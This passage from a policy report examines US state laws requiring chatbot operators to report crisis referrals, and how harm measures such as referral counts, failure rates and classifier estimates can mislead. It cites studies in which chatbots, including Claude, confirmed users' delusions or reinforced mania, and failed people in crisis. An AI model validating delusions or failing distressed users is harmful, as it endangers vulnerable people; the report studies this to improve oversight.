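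Some of the remaining supporters may not have noticed that the bill's reporting requirement had changed. The Senate's analysis of 11 September still quoted a letter from the California State Association of Psychiatrists praising the bill for making operators report suicidal thoughts among minors. The association said the data would help policymakers understand how chatbots affect young people's mental health. By then the bill required operators to report only referrals, and didn't require them to separate minors from adults.

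Industry groups had called the reporting and audit requirements too burdensome, which may explain the amendments. The judiciary committee had also warned in July that requiring the original counts might violate companies' right to free speech, and the bill's author had offered to narrow them.

### Oregon and Washington

Oregon and Washington passed similar laws in 2026.

| | California SB 243 | Oregon SB 1546 | Washington HB 2225 |
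|---|---|---|---|
| Number required | Referrals in the previous calendar year | Referrals in the previous calendar year | Referrals in the previous calendar year |
| Where it appears | Sent to the Office of Suicide Prevention, which posts the data | A public website | The operator's website and app |
| When | Yearly from 1 July 2027 | By 31 December each year | No fixed date; law in force from 1 January 2027 |
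| Can the operator add context? | Not in the report | Yes | Yes |
| Who can sue | People the violation injured | People the violation injured | The attorney general and injured consumers |

Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) requires operators to post their reports on a public website. It doesn't require any agency to receive the reports, compile them or check whether any are missing. Some commentaries say that operators must report to the Oregon Health Authority, but the enrolled text, the version both chambers passed, doesn't mention the authority.

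The Oregon bill sets no start date, so it takes effect on 1 January 2027 under the state's default rule. The first report is due by the end of that year, so it should cover 2026. But operators must report referrals made under the law's own protocol requirement, which wasn't in force in 2026, so an operator could argue that it has no referrals to count until the 2028 report.

Operators may have to disclose figures sooner under Washington's law. *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (Washington State Legislature, 2026), in the version the state House sent to the Senate, requires operators to disclose the previous year's referrals and takes effect on 1 January 2027. They therefore seem to be required to disclose their 2026 count from that day, though the text gives no deadline.

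The three counts won't cover quite the same thing. Washington includes eating disorders among the signs of self-harm that an operator must look for, and the other two laws don't mention them. If a chatbot refers 50,000 people over suicidal thoughts and 10,000 over eating disorders, its Washington figure could be 60,000 and its California figure 50,000. Oregon's figure would probably cover only people in Oregon, because the law requires a protocol as a condition of giving "users in this state" access. An operator may include the same referral in more than one figure, so adding the three together could overstate the total.

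### Other state laws

By late August 2026, 15 states had enacted 16 laws specifically about chatbots (Gluck and Fryc, 2026, *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker*). Many do not require operators to report statistics. Maine's law only requires operators to disclose that a chatbot isn't human. New York's 2025 law on AI companions requires a reminder of this every three hours and a protocol for suicidal users, but no yearly count.

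*Common Chatbot Provisions* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) reports that in February 2026 Arizona, Hawaii and Nebraska were considering provisions on public reporting of safety protocols and incidents. Arizona's governor later vetoed a chatbot bill, while Hawaii and Nebraska enacted laws. The reporting provisions may have been dropped before enactment, as California's audit requirement was, so only the enacted text shows what operators in Hawaii and Nebraska must report.

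Summaries of these laws can also mislead. The tracker's category "transparency reporting" covers anything an operator must send to an attorney general or publish on its website, so it could include both a law that requires a number and one that only requires a description of the crisis protocol. A comparison between states therefore needs to check whether each statute itself requires a count, sets the period it covers, and says who must publish it.

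More laws are likely. By November 2026, legislators in 37 states had introduced nearly 126 chatbot bills that year, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). If many states set their own rules for counting harms, operators could face dozens of slightly different definitions, much as drug companies did before regulators agreed on a common report.

### California's second law

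Governor Gavin Newsom signed a second companion chatbot law, SB 1119, on 10 September 2026. It is known as Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after discussing his suicidal thoughts with ChatGPT. OpenAI supported the bill, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026).

The new law leaves SB 243's yearly report unchanged and adds no requirement to report harm statistics. Starting in July 2027, the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) requires operators that allow children to assess risks before they release a new or substantially changed chatbot. By 1 January 2029, and every two years after that, an independent auditor must examine whether the operator follows the law. Companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue are exempt from audits until 2032.

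Auditors will look at policies, internal controls and the tests that operators ran on their safeguards. The auditors don't have to report how many children showed signs of suicidal planning or how often the chatbot answered them badly. Within 90 days of receiving an audit, the operator must post a "high-level summary" on its website. The state's attorney general gets a fuller summary and can obtain the whole report for cause, but must keep it confidential. Parents may therefore learn that an auditor found the crisis protocol satisfactory, but not how often it failed.

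Under the same law, an operator that knows a child has died or seriously harmed themselves because of conversations with its chatbot must notify a parent, if practicable, and keep the records for at least three years. It doesn't have to tell the state. By 2028, the attorney general must set up a way for consumers to submit complaints. Consumers could report outcomes that operators never see, but the law doesn't require anyone to publish the number of complaints.

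An earlier draft of the law included a yearly public report by the attorney general and a process for giving researchers anonymised, aggregated audit data, according to the California Legislature's analysis, *SB 1119*. The enacted law includes neither. For the second year running, legislators strengthened the rules on how chatbots must behave but dropped much of the reporting that could have shown whether the rules work.

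A California Assembly analysis describes a related bill, apparently AB 1988, that would have required operators to pause a chatbot during a credible crisis until a human moderator had reviewed the conversation. Operators would also have had to file another yearly report with the Office of Suicide Prevention. Gluck and Fryc list AB 1988 as inactive.

### Whether ChatGPT is a companion chatbot

All three referral laws probably cover apps like Replika and Character.AI, whose users create artificial friends and partners. It is less clear whether the laws cover general assistants like ChatGPT and Gemini, which most people use for other things.

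California's definition covers chatbots that give human-like responses and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs", which includes being able to sustain a relationship across several interactions. The law exempts bots used *only* for purposes such as customer service or productivity, but people use ChatGPT for much more than that. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026), a law firm's commentary, concludes that the definition probably covers some general-purpose chatbots. The trade group TechNet read it the same way in 2025 and opposed the bill partly for that reason. It asked whether a chatbot that conducts a mock job interview would be meeting a social need.

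California's law on companion bots probably covers ChatGPT, though no court appears to have decided the question. The best argument against coverage is that the legislature's own analyses contrast "general-purpose models like ChatGPT or Gemini" with companion bots, which a company could cite as evidence that legislators meant to leave assistants out. But courts usually start with the words of a law, and this law's definition doesn't mention marketing or a product's main purpose. OpenAI's own October 2025 estimate of emotionally attached users also makes it harder to argue that ChatGPT can't sustain a relationship. A year later, legislators reused the definition in a law named after a ChatGPT user.

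Washington's definition is even broader. It leaves out the phrase about social needs, and a business or productivity bot isn't exempt if it can sustain a relationship and produce replies likely to stir a user's emotions.

Oregon's law is narrower, covering systems *designed* to simulate a relationship by doing three things together: remembering earlier conversations, keeping up a personal dialogue, and asking unprompted questions about emotional topics. A chatbot that answers a question about pasta and then asks whether the user still misses his father would probably meet the third condition, but one that asks about feelings only after the user mentions them might not. OpenAI could reasonably argue that ChatGPT falls outside this law.

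None of the three laws creates a register of covered chatbots. If a company posts no Oregon count, a reader can't tell whether it has broken the law or decided that the law doesn't apply. Companies could remove the doubt by stating which products they consider covered in each state, and regulators could ask them to.

The duty also falls on the operator that offers the chatbot to users. If a small company builds a companion app on OpenAI's model, that company would normally have to report the app's referrals. A count published for ChatGPT would then leave out many conversations in other apps that use the same model.

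### Who can punish a missing or false report

California and Oregon let people sue for at least $1,000 per violation, but only if the violation injured them. A suicidal user who comes to harm after a chatbot fails to refer them to crisis services could meet that requirement, but few people could show that a late report injured them. According to the judiciary committee's analysis of SB 243, procedural violations without actual harm won't support a claim.

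California's public prosecutors might be able to use the state's general law against unlawful business practices instead. SB 1119 allows them to seek up to $15,000 per affected child for an intentional violation, but those penalties apply to the new law's own duties, not to SB 243's yearly report.

Washington has the strongest enforcement of the three. It treats any violation as an unfair or deceptive practice under the state's consumer protection act, which the attorney general can enforce without waiting for an injured person to sue. A Washington operator therefore takes a real legal risk if it publishes nothing or publishes a false count, but the attorney general would need the operator's internal records to prove that the count was wrong.

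### Duties to report single incidents

Some laws require developers to report individual serious events, as drug companies do within 15 days. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of the most powerful models to report safety incidents, according to FKKS's *Everything You Need to Know About U.S. AI Legislation and Regulation*. Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days to report a critical incident to the state's emergency services office, or 24 hours to alert an authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

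These laws target catastrophes. SB 53's critical incidents include injuries caused by stolen models, by a developer losing control of a model, or by dangers that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people at once. Separate suicides after months of conversation with a chatbot wouldn't normally qualify, no matter how many there were.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is closer to the drug rules. Companies that sign its safety chapter, as OpenAI has, agree to report serious incidents involving their most capable models to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. After learning that their model was involved, they have up to 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report serious harm to someone's physical or mental health. The code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act separately requires developers of these models to report serious incidents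 without undue delay.

In Europe, a company that learned its chatbot had encouraged a suicide could have to report it. But the duty starts only once the company learns that its model was involved, which may never happen. The reports go to authorities, and the public gets no regular count of them. They also couldn't be used to calculate a rate of harm without a total to divide by, such as the number of users.

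### Investigations and federal bills

American authorities can demand data that companies are not legally required to publish. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they measure and monitor their chatbots' negative effects on children and teenagers. The commission can issue such orders for a study without accusing anyone of breaking the law. In 2026 a group of states subpoenaed OpenAI.

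Investigators can ask for what the referral laws omit, such as internal estimates of prevalence and tests of a classifier's accuracy, and can follow up when an answer is vague. But the companies' answers are largely confidential, though the Federal Trade Commission may publish general findings from its orders. Investigations also end, and the Commission has no duty to collect the same figures again the next year. Investigations are better suited to finding out what companies already measure, which would help legislators decide what a regular report could reasonably include.

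Congress is considering several bills. By late August 2026, the House had passed the KIDS Act, and Senate committees had approved the CHATBOT Act and the Youth AI Privacy Act, according to Gluck and Fryc. IAPP's *A view from DC*, written before the House passed the KIDS Act, says the package would create a federal standard for chatbots. The article mentions transparency requirements, breaks after three hours of uninterrupted use and mental health safeguards, but no recurring count of users in crisis.

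A federal standard could reduce what the public learns if Congress also bars states from regulating the same subject. Depending on its wording, such a ban might end California's reporting requirement before the first report is due. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 favoured a single national framework and told the Justice Department to challenge some state AI laws in court, although its plan for federal legislation would spare state laws on child safety. The referral laws protect adults as well as children, so that exception might not fully protect them.

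National rules could also improve on the state laws. A single definition and reporting period would make companies' reports comparable, and a federal agency could employ people who understand the measurements. Anyone judging a federal bill should therefore check whether it overrides state reports and, if so, whether it replaces them with something at least as informative.

### The free speech objection

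The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to make companies speak as well as its power to silence them. The leading case on safety reports is *X Corp. v. Bonta*, which the federal appeals court for the western states decided in 2024. That court's rulings bind federal trial courts in California, Oregon and Washington, so the case matters for all three referral laws.

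The case concerned a California law that required large social media companies to report to the attorney general twice a year. They had to state whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and misinformation, explain how they moderated that content, and give figures on the posts they had flagged in each category. X argued that the law forced it to take public positions on controversial subjects.

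The court agreed that X was likely to win and blocked those parts of the law while the case continued. It found that the reports were compelled speech about the content of other speech and went beyond ordinary commercial information, so it applied *strict scrutiny*, which requires a state to show that its law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. California failed this test because it could have pursued its aim in less burdensome ways.

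Courts can apply a much more lenient test when a state requires a business to disclose facts about a product. Under this test, from the 1985 case *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel*, the state can require the business to disclose accurate, uncontroversial facts if the disclosure is reasonably related to a substantial government interest. The judiciary committee thought the test would probably protect SB 243's notices telling users that a chatbot isn't human. The test is much less certain to protect a yearly report.

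The committee saw arguments on both sides when it examined the July 2025 draft. Much like the social media law, the draft would have made companies identify and count particular things that users said. A court might also see the report as interfering with a company's decisions about what its chatbot should say in sensitive conversations. But the draft would have required less information than the social media law, and less often. It also didn't concern political opinions, and it served the state's compelling interest in preventing suicide.

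The referral count that replaced those figures is probably easier to defend. An operator reports how many times it showed users a notice, which is a fact about its own product, and needn't publish a judgment about how many conversations were suicidal. A company can report that it issued 80,000 notices without taking a side in a public controversy, but to report 80,000 pieces of "extremism" it has to decide what extremism is.

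A company could still challenge the requirement to report the count. To send a notice, it has to decide which messages express suicidal thoughts, so the number depends on a judgment about speech. Requiring only statistics wouldn't necessarily protect the law, since the court blocked the social media law's statistics requirements too. Operators must also publish details of their protocols, which look more like the moderation policies in the X case. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposed a draft of the law, arguing that its requirement to have a suicide protocol was itself an unconstitutional regulation of speech. If a court accepted that argument, operators would have no compulsory referrals to count.

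The bare count seems likely to survive a legal challenge, mainly because suicide is a less contested category than misinformation and companies would have to disclose so little. In a fuller report, a state could with some confidence require companies to report how common stated suicide plans are, because clinicians have established ways of recognising them. Requiring figures on "unhealthy emotional reliance" on a chatbot would probably be riskier, because the term has no agreed definition and a company could object that the state was forcing it to call some of its customers' attachments unhealthy.

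Requiring companies to report a response failure rate would raise a similar problem, because they would have to describe some of their chatbots' replies as bad. Legislators could reduce the risk by letting each company apply its own published standard, but then the rates wouldn't be comparable between companies. Commissioning independent tests wouldn't force companies to make a statement, but the tests can't show how many real users are in danger.

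## Choosing what to count

Legislators in California, Oregon and Washington chose to count referrals. Someone designing a public report could choose from at least five other measures, and readers would learn something different from each.

| Measure | What readers can learn from it | What else moves it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of users with a signal | How many people in distress use the chatbot | Who joins or leaves, how much each person writes, how the developer defines the signal |
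| Share of messages with a signal | How much of the chatbot's traffic concerns distress | How much everyone else uses the chatbot |
| Response failure rate | How often the chatbot answers people in distress badly | A new standard, or a different mix of easy and hard conversations |
| Referral count | How many times the chatbot pointed someone to a crisis service | The number of users, their distress, detection, and the threshold for showing a hotline |
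| Change in the same users over time | Whether people get better or worse while they use the chatbot | Natural recovery, and people who stop using it |
| Deaths and hospital admissions | How often users come to serious harm | The number of users, and how often families and doctors report a link |

### Users, conversations and messages

The share of users is the best guide to how many people are in distress, because it counts each person once. The share of messages depends heavily on how many messages everyone else sends. Suppose 1,000 people send 100,000 messages a week, and 50 of those are about suicide. If the programmers among them start long coding sessions that double the total, the share falls from 0.05% to 0.025%, although the same people still send 50 messages about suicide. The share of users can shift too, falling by a third if 500 people join only to get help with spreadsheets.

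Anthropic, which makes Claude, counts conversations. Its report *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) covers about 4.5 million of them and classes 2.9% as emotional, a category that ranges from relationship advice to companionship. Because the company didn't group the conversations by user, the 2.9% could come from a small group who talked to Claude every night or a much larger group who did so once.

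All of these shares depend on the definition. The medical reference service epocrates describes an analysis of 620,699 public ChatGPT conversations. The same classifier labeled 0.21% of them as being about mental health when a real person had to be seeking help for a psychological problem, and 4.90% when any mental health content was enough. The University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice* reports that a later Anthropic analysis found around 6% of a million Claude conversations sought personal advice. This new category covered any advice about a person's life, and over a third of it concerned careers or money, so the figure doesn't mean emotional use had doubled since the 2.9%.

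Talk about mental health is also a weak guide to who is ill. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026) matched people's chat histories with their scores on a standard depression questionnaire. On average, mental health made up 5.7% of conversations for people whose scores suggested at least moderate depression, and 3.1% for the rest.

### Bad replies

Developers have more control over the response failure rate than over any other measure of harm, but they first have to decide what counts as a failure. The rate depends heavily on that decision, as *DistressBench* shows (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026). The test, published in October 2026 by the data company Scale AI, gave 25 models 718 simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, in which clinicians wrote the user's side. Each conversation had its own checklist of about ten items, such as recognising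 the danger or naming a suitable crisis service, and a panel of three AI models checked the replies against it. The best model satisfied 88.4% of the checklist by weight, and the median model 71.4%.

Even when a model met every item about recognising the crisis, it missed at least one item about resources 35.3% of the time. TIME's summary was that chatbots "frequently fail to refer users to resources" (Nix (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*). Rein and colleagues examined 200 of these incomplete replies and found that most offered some help, so readers would be wrong to conclude from TIME's summary that a third of people in crisis got no referral.

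| What counts as a failure | Share of the 200 | Approximate share of all recognised crises |
|---|---|---|
| Missing any resource step the clinician specified | 100% | 35% |
| Naming no crisis line or emergency service | 23% | 8% |
| Offering no route to human help in the final reply | 18% | 6% |
| Offering no route to human help at any point | 5.5% | 2% |

The last column assumes that replies that met every resource item also offered help. A developer could publish the 2% figure and a critic the 35% figure from the same conversations. A good report would give the rates of serious failures and incomplete answers separately.

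The standard also has to cover empty replies. One model in the test gave no reply in 7.5% of conversations, including 34.2% of those with an escalating pattern but only 0.8% of those about planning suicide. Rein and colleagues scored an empty reply as zero, but a standard that checks only for harmful content would pass it. Length matters too, because longer replies tended to meet more items. The top model's median reply was 747 words, which may be more than a person in crisis will read.

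Anthropic has counted bad replies in real conversations. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. About one in 300 involved a severely vulnerable user. In 0.076%, there was severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for instance because Claude confirmed a delusion about a government plot. In 0.048%, the user gave signs of having come to hold a distorted belief, for instance by acting on it. The researchers think the last figure is probably an underestimate, because people may not return to the chat to describe what happened.

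The 0.076% is a share of all conversations, including a great many about software, so it does not measure how often Claude fails users who voice a delusion. Suppose every conversation counted in the 0.076% involved such a user. Claude would have failed these users 76% of the time if they accounted for 0.1% of all conversations, and 7.6% of the time if they accounted for 1%.

User ratings can't replace a clinical standard. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. Such conversations also became more common during 2025 among those with user feedback. The researchers couldn't tell whether Claude had changed, its users had changed, or only the kind of person who sends feedback had changed.

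### Why a referral count is ambiguous

Suppose an operator reports 1 million referrals one year and 1.5 million the next. The table gives four possible explanations, in millions of conversations.

| | Called for a referral | Got one | Missed | Got one without needing it | Reported referrals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Second year, with 50% more users | 3.0 | 1.35 | 1.65 | 0.15 | 1.5 |
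| Second year, with more distress among the same users | 3.1 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Second year, with better detection | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Second year, with a lower threshold for showing a hotline | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The number of people the chatbot misses falls by almost half if detection improves, but rises by half or more if the user base grows or becomes more distressed. If the threshold for referring users to hotlines is lowered, most of the extra referrals go to people who don't need them, and some of those people may learn to ignore hotlines.

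Product design can also change the count. Some chatbot apps display crisis resources in a banner outside the reply. Transluce found that, apart from these banners, the consumer apps were generally no safer than the versions that outside programmers use. An operator that shows a banner after each of 20 messages in one conversation could report one referral or 20.

Readers would learn much more from the first three columns than from the last. An operator can estimate the first three by having clinicians read a random sample of conversations, including some in which the chatbot gave no referral.

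### From a weekly share to a yearly one

OpenAI reports that 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning in a given week, which gives only a wide range for the share who do so in a year. With a constant user base, the yearly share lies between 0.15%, if the same people show signs every week, and 7.8%, if nobody shows them in more than one week. It equals 7.8% divided by the average number of weeks in which an affected person shows signs. In a user base of a billion, an average of four weeks gives about 2%, or 20 million people, and an average of 13 weeks gives 0.6%, or 6 million.

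What a developer should do depends on whether users are in crisis every week or only once in a year. People in crisis every week need lasting care, and a chatbot that keeps giving them the same hotline number is probably not helping much. For someone who has one crisis in a year, the chatbot's first reply matters a great deal.

Developers can't learn how common recurrence is just by following up one week's group. Suppose 100 people show the signal every week, and each week another 100 people show it for the only time that year. In any given week, half of the people who show the signal are those who show it every week. Over the year, they are only 100 of 5,300 people, or less than 2%. Reports therefore need to give the number of different users who showed the signal over a quarter or year, alongside the weekly figure.

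Outsiders can't easily produce this number. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of public chat records, had to treat each scrambled internet address as one user, and it discarded 677,000 conversations to remove addresses that probably belonged to shared networks. A developer can count accounts instead, though some people have two and others share one. But a yearly count requires the developer to keep a record of which users seemed suicidal for months. A quarterly count is less intrusive and would still narrow the range considerably.

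### Comparing users with the general population

In the US government's 2023 survey on drug use and health, about 5% of adults said they had seriously thought about suicide in the past year, and about 1.4% said they had made a plan. The 1.4% figure more closely matches OpenAI's category and falls well inside the range of 0.15% to 7.8%. OpenAI's estimate is therefore compatible with its users planning suicide either much less or much more often than American adults.

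The World Health Organization estimates that roughly one person in 300 has schizophrenia, which is over four times OpenAI's figure of 0.07% for possible psychosis or mania. This difference isn't evidence that ChatGPT users are healthier, because many people with schizophrenia have no acute symptoms in a given week, don't use ChatGPT, or never mention their delusions to it. OpenAI's category also includes mania, which is usually a symptom of a different illness.

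Matching the definitions and periods would make the comparison fairer, but it still wouldn't show whether chatbots help or harm. Suppose a careful survey found that 2% of ChatGPT users and 1% of other people had planned suicide in the past year. ChatGPT might have doubled the risk, or suicidal people might be twice as likely to use it because it is free and available at any hour. It might even be preventing suicide plans, if the rate among its users would otherwise have been 3%. Equal rates wouldn't show that ChatGPT was harmless either, because it could have attracted people at unusually low risk and raised their risk to the average.

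### Deaths and hospital admissions

Deaths matter more than any sign in a conversation, but a count of them is very hard to interpret. About nine people in every 100,000 worldwide die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT's billion weekly users died by suicide at the same rate, there would be about 90,000 deaths a year, or 1,700 a week, even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone.

A developer learns of only a small and unrepresentative part of these deaths, mostly through lawsuits and the news. Surveys are selective too. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) collected 185 reports of mental health harm linked to chatbots, of which 11 mentioned suicidal thoughts and four mentioned a death by suicide. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a survey of 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, in which 30 said, without being asked, that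 the app had stopped their suicidal thoughts. The first survey looked for people who had been harmed, and the second reached only people who used Replika, so comparing the four deaths with the 30 students would not show how harm and benefit balance overall.

Medical records are more reliable about what happened to the patient, but counts based on them have a similar weakness. Aarhus University's *New research*, on the Danish study of psychiatric notes, reports a clear rise in entries that mention potentially harmful chatbot use. The entries may have increased because chatbots are harming more patients, because more patients are using them, or because more doctors are asking about them.

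Even with a full record, someone has to decide which cases to include. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a patient whose chatbot use was one of several factors in the illness but not the main cause. A company could leave this patient out if it had to count admissions "caused by" its product, but would have to include the patient if the rule covered admissions "involving" its product.

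Outcomes are still needed despite these problems. Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues (2026) argue in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* that clinicians can't reliably read someone's mental state from a transcript, and some of the patients at highest risk say the least. A response failure rate would miss people who deteriorate without the chatbot writing anything overtly unsafe, for instance because they stay up all night talking to it.

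### Studies that could show cause

Following the same people over time can show whether they improve, but not necessarily why, because people often seek help at their worst moment and then recover anyway. Anthropic found that users' messages became slightly more positive during emotional conversations, but cautioned that users may simply describe a problem first and then discuss it in more neutral language. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues, 2026) followed users of Ash, a mental health chatbot, for their first four weeks. Four weeks is long enough to see changes that a single conversation can't show, but people who feel worse may drop out before the end.

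A randomly chosen comparison group solves much of this problem. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a trial of a wellbeing app called Flourish. Loneliness fell over the semester in both groups, though it fell faster among people who had the app. Without the group that didn't have it, the researchers might have credited Flourish with the whole improvement. The app had no detectable effect on negative emotions. In a smaller trial, 183 people either chatted with an AI companion every day for 21 days or played word games, and the chatbot made no overall difference to loneliness or relationships. Neither result shows how months of heavy ChatGPT use affect someone prone to delusions.

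Trials of this size also can't measure effects on deaths. At nine suicides per 100,000 people a year, researchers would need about 4 million people in each group for a good chance of detecting a 20% fall within a year. A large developer could reach such numbers by releasing a safety feature to randomly chosen users first, but it would still need a way to learn who died. More common outcomes, such as lost sleep, stronger delusions and hospital admissions, are more practical to measure. Morrin and colleagues propose inviting patients to donate their transcripts and let researchers link them to health records. The next step would be supervised experiments with different chatbot settings, such as how readily the chatbot agrees. This work takes years and needs ethical oversight, so it belongs in separate studies rather than a quarterly table.

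### A minimum set

A regular public report could start with four measures:

1. The number and share of active users who showed each signal in an average week, and the number of different users who showed it at least once over the whole quarter.
2. The response failure rate for each signal, with dangerous replies, such as encouragement or instructions, separate from omissions.
3. The share of conversations calling for a referral in which the chatbot gave one, next to the raw referral count that state laws require.
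4. The total number of active users, conversations and messages.

The three signals OpenAI counted in October 2025 are a sensible start because each already has a first estimate. Emotional attachment has the weakest definition of the three, so a legislature might reasonably leave reporting on it voluntary. Reports of individual deaths and hospital admissions should go to an authority that can investigate them, as they do for medicines, because a public tally would mostly reflect which families had hired lawyers.

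Developers should break the figures down by age group, language and model, because the overall rate can change even when the rate for each group stays the same. Suppose a chatbot fails 2% of distressed users who write in English and 10% of those who write in other languages. If the second group grows from 20% to 40% of distressed users, the overall failure rate rises from 3.6% to 5.2%, although the chatbot is no worse for either group.

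Independent tests leave gaps in two of these breakdowns. *DistressBench* is in English and assumes American crisis services. The models it tested scored almost the same with users under 18 as with adults, but it didn't check for the resources minors specifically need. Results can also differ widely between models. In Transluce's simulations, the newest models reinforced delusions or mania in 2 to 36% of conversations, while three older ones did so in 69 to 82%. Developers should publish the three breakdowns separately, because combining them would leave some groups, such as teenagers who write in Danish to an old model, with too few cases to be informative.

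There are good arguments for a longer list. Georgetown's institute objected that OpenAI left out substance abuse, and Arturo Bejar's experience at Meta suggests that managers neglect whatever the company doesn't measure. According to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), most tests of chatbots and mental health focus on emergencies, so they provide little information about everyday distress. The four measures above are also biased toward emergencies.

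Every extra signal means more scanning of private conversations and another definition to keep stable. It also gives the company another chance to find good news. If nothing has really changed, and each of a report's 20 independent measures has a one in 40 chance of showing a seemingly significant improvement, the chance that at least one will do so is about 40%. The company can then lead its press release with that one. Developers could study eating disorders or substance abuse in one-off reports, and add a signal to the regular set only once clinicians can agree on which conversations show it.

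## Measuring rare signals and comparing one report with the next

Nobody can read a billion people's conversations every week, so a developer has to estimate how many users show a harm signal. A sound estimate takes six steps:

1. Write a definition of the signal.
2. Run a classifier that flags users whose conversations seem to fit the definition.
3. Draw a random sample of users, including some the classifier didn't flag.
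4. Have clinicians label the sample without seeing what the classifier decided.
5. Use their labels to correct the classifier's count.
6. Publish the result with a range that reflects the remaining uncertainty.

OpenAI's October 2025 post describes its definitions in outline and admits that its classifier makes mistakes. It mentions no random sample, correction or range.

### Writing the definition

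The word "suicidal" covers anything from a passing wish not to exist to an attempt in progress. *Beyond the Flag* (Krishnan, Ahn and Kim, 2026) separates four levels, adapted from a standard clinical scale. At the lowest, someone mentions suicide only in general or out of concern for another person. At the second, they feel hopeless or wish they didn't exist, but have no plan. At the third, they are considering a method or have the means, and at the fourth, they describe a past or imminent attempt. OpenAI's user figure counts explicit planning or intent, so it probably starts around the third level, but the published definition is too short to confirm this.

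Three researchers, including Ahn and Kim, tested OpenAI's moderation tool, which other developers can build into their products, on 516 posts from a Reddit forum about suicide. The tool was good at separating the two lower levels of danger from the two upper ones, but it put too many posts in the top level. An operator that used it as its "evidence-based method" under California's law could therefore report far too many people in the most acute danger. General-purpose models did better at telling the levels apart when given a psychiatrist's definition of each. The same psychiatrist wrote the definitions and labelled all the posts, so the test measures how well models follow one clinician's scale. Ahn works for the company Wondi AI, and Kim worked there during the study.

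A definition also has to settle whether jokes, fiction and worries about other people count. For *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents*, Bloom, Treves and colleagues (2026) collected what teenagers typed on their phones and used a list of words and phrases to flag possible references to suicide. Staff read all 8,247 flagged entries from one group and found that 4,399 were about suicide or self-harm. Of those, an estimated 20% were jokes or exaggeration, and only 14.5% expressed the teenager's own current, active suicidal thoughts or behaviour in earnest. Depending on the definition, the same texts could yield a count of 8,247, 4,399 or roughly 640. Teenagers probably joke less with a chatbot than with their friends, but nobody has published the equivalent figures for ChatGPT.

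Readers can judge a definition only if the developer publishes it in full, with examples of borderline cases. OpenAI has come close to doing this. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes 25 classifiers for signs such as loneliness and dependence, and OpenAI put them in a public code repository.

### Why many flags are wrong

A classifier's *sensitivity* is the share of true cases it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of non-cases it leaves unflagged. When a signal is rare, even a classifier with excellent specificity produces many false alarms. In a footnote to its October 2025 post, OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where a highly accurate test may still flag more healthy people than sick ones. With a specificity of 99.9%, such a test would flag about ten healthy people for every sick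 one.

OpenAI hasn't published its error rates, so this example uses invented ones. Suppose 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning, and the classifier has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.9%. Among a million users, 1,500 show these signs, and the classifier flags 1,200 of them. It also wrongly flags about 1,000 of the other 998,500. That makes 0.22% of users flagged, of whom only about 55% are true cases. A developer that published the flagged share as the prevalence would overstate it by almost half.

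Errors also add up over a week of messages. If a classifier wrongly flags one harmless message in 100,000, someone who sends 100 messages a week has about a 0.1% chance of being counted by mistake. If people start sending 150 messages a week, that chance rises to about 0.15%. The published share of users in distress then goes up only because people are chatting more. Developers therefore need to test their classifiers on whole weeks of use as well as on single messages.

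### How accurate classifiers have been in tests

A 2026 review, *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, describes research on real-time detection of suicide risk in consumer chatbots as "virtually nonexistent". The closest evidence from real conversations comes from Ash, a mental health chatbot. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) examined 600 Ash conversations drawn at random. Several of the researchers work for the company that makes Ash. An AI classifier, which assessed each conversation four times, flagged 11 of them. Clinicians who couldn't see the classifier's results found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six conversations, all of which the classifier had flagged.

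Companies and researchers often test classifiers on sets in which about half the items are true cases, which makes a classifier look much better than it would in ordinary use. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025) reports such a test for a crisis filter from the health technology company Verily, and *AI Psychosis* (2026) reports one for a classifier that detects delusional language.

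| Classifier and test material | True cases in the test | True cases it flagged | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verily's crisis filter, 1,800 items | About 50% | 99% | 99% |
| Delusion classifier, Reddit posts | About 50% | 88% | 94% |
| Ash's AI judge, 600 random conversations | 1% | 100% (6 of 6) | 55% (6 of 11) |
| Word list, 171,468 entries typed by teenagers | 0.44% | 86% | 57% |
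| GPT-4o mini, the same entries | 0.44% | 86% | 36% |

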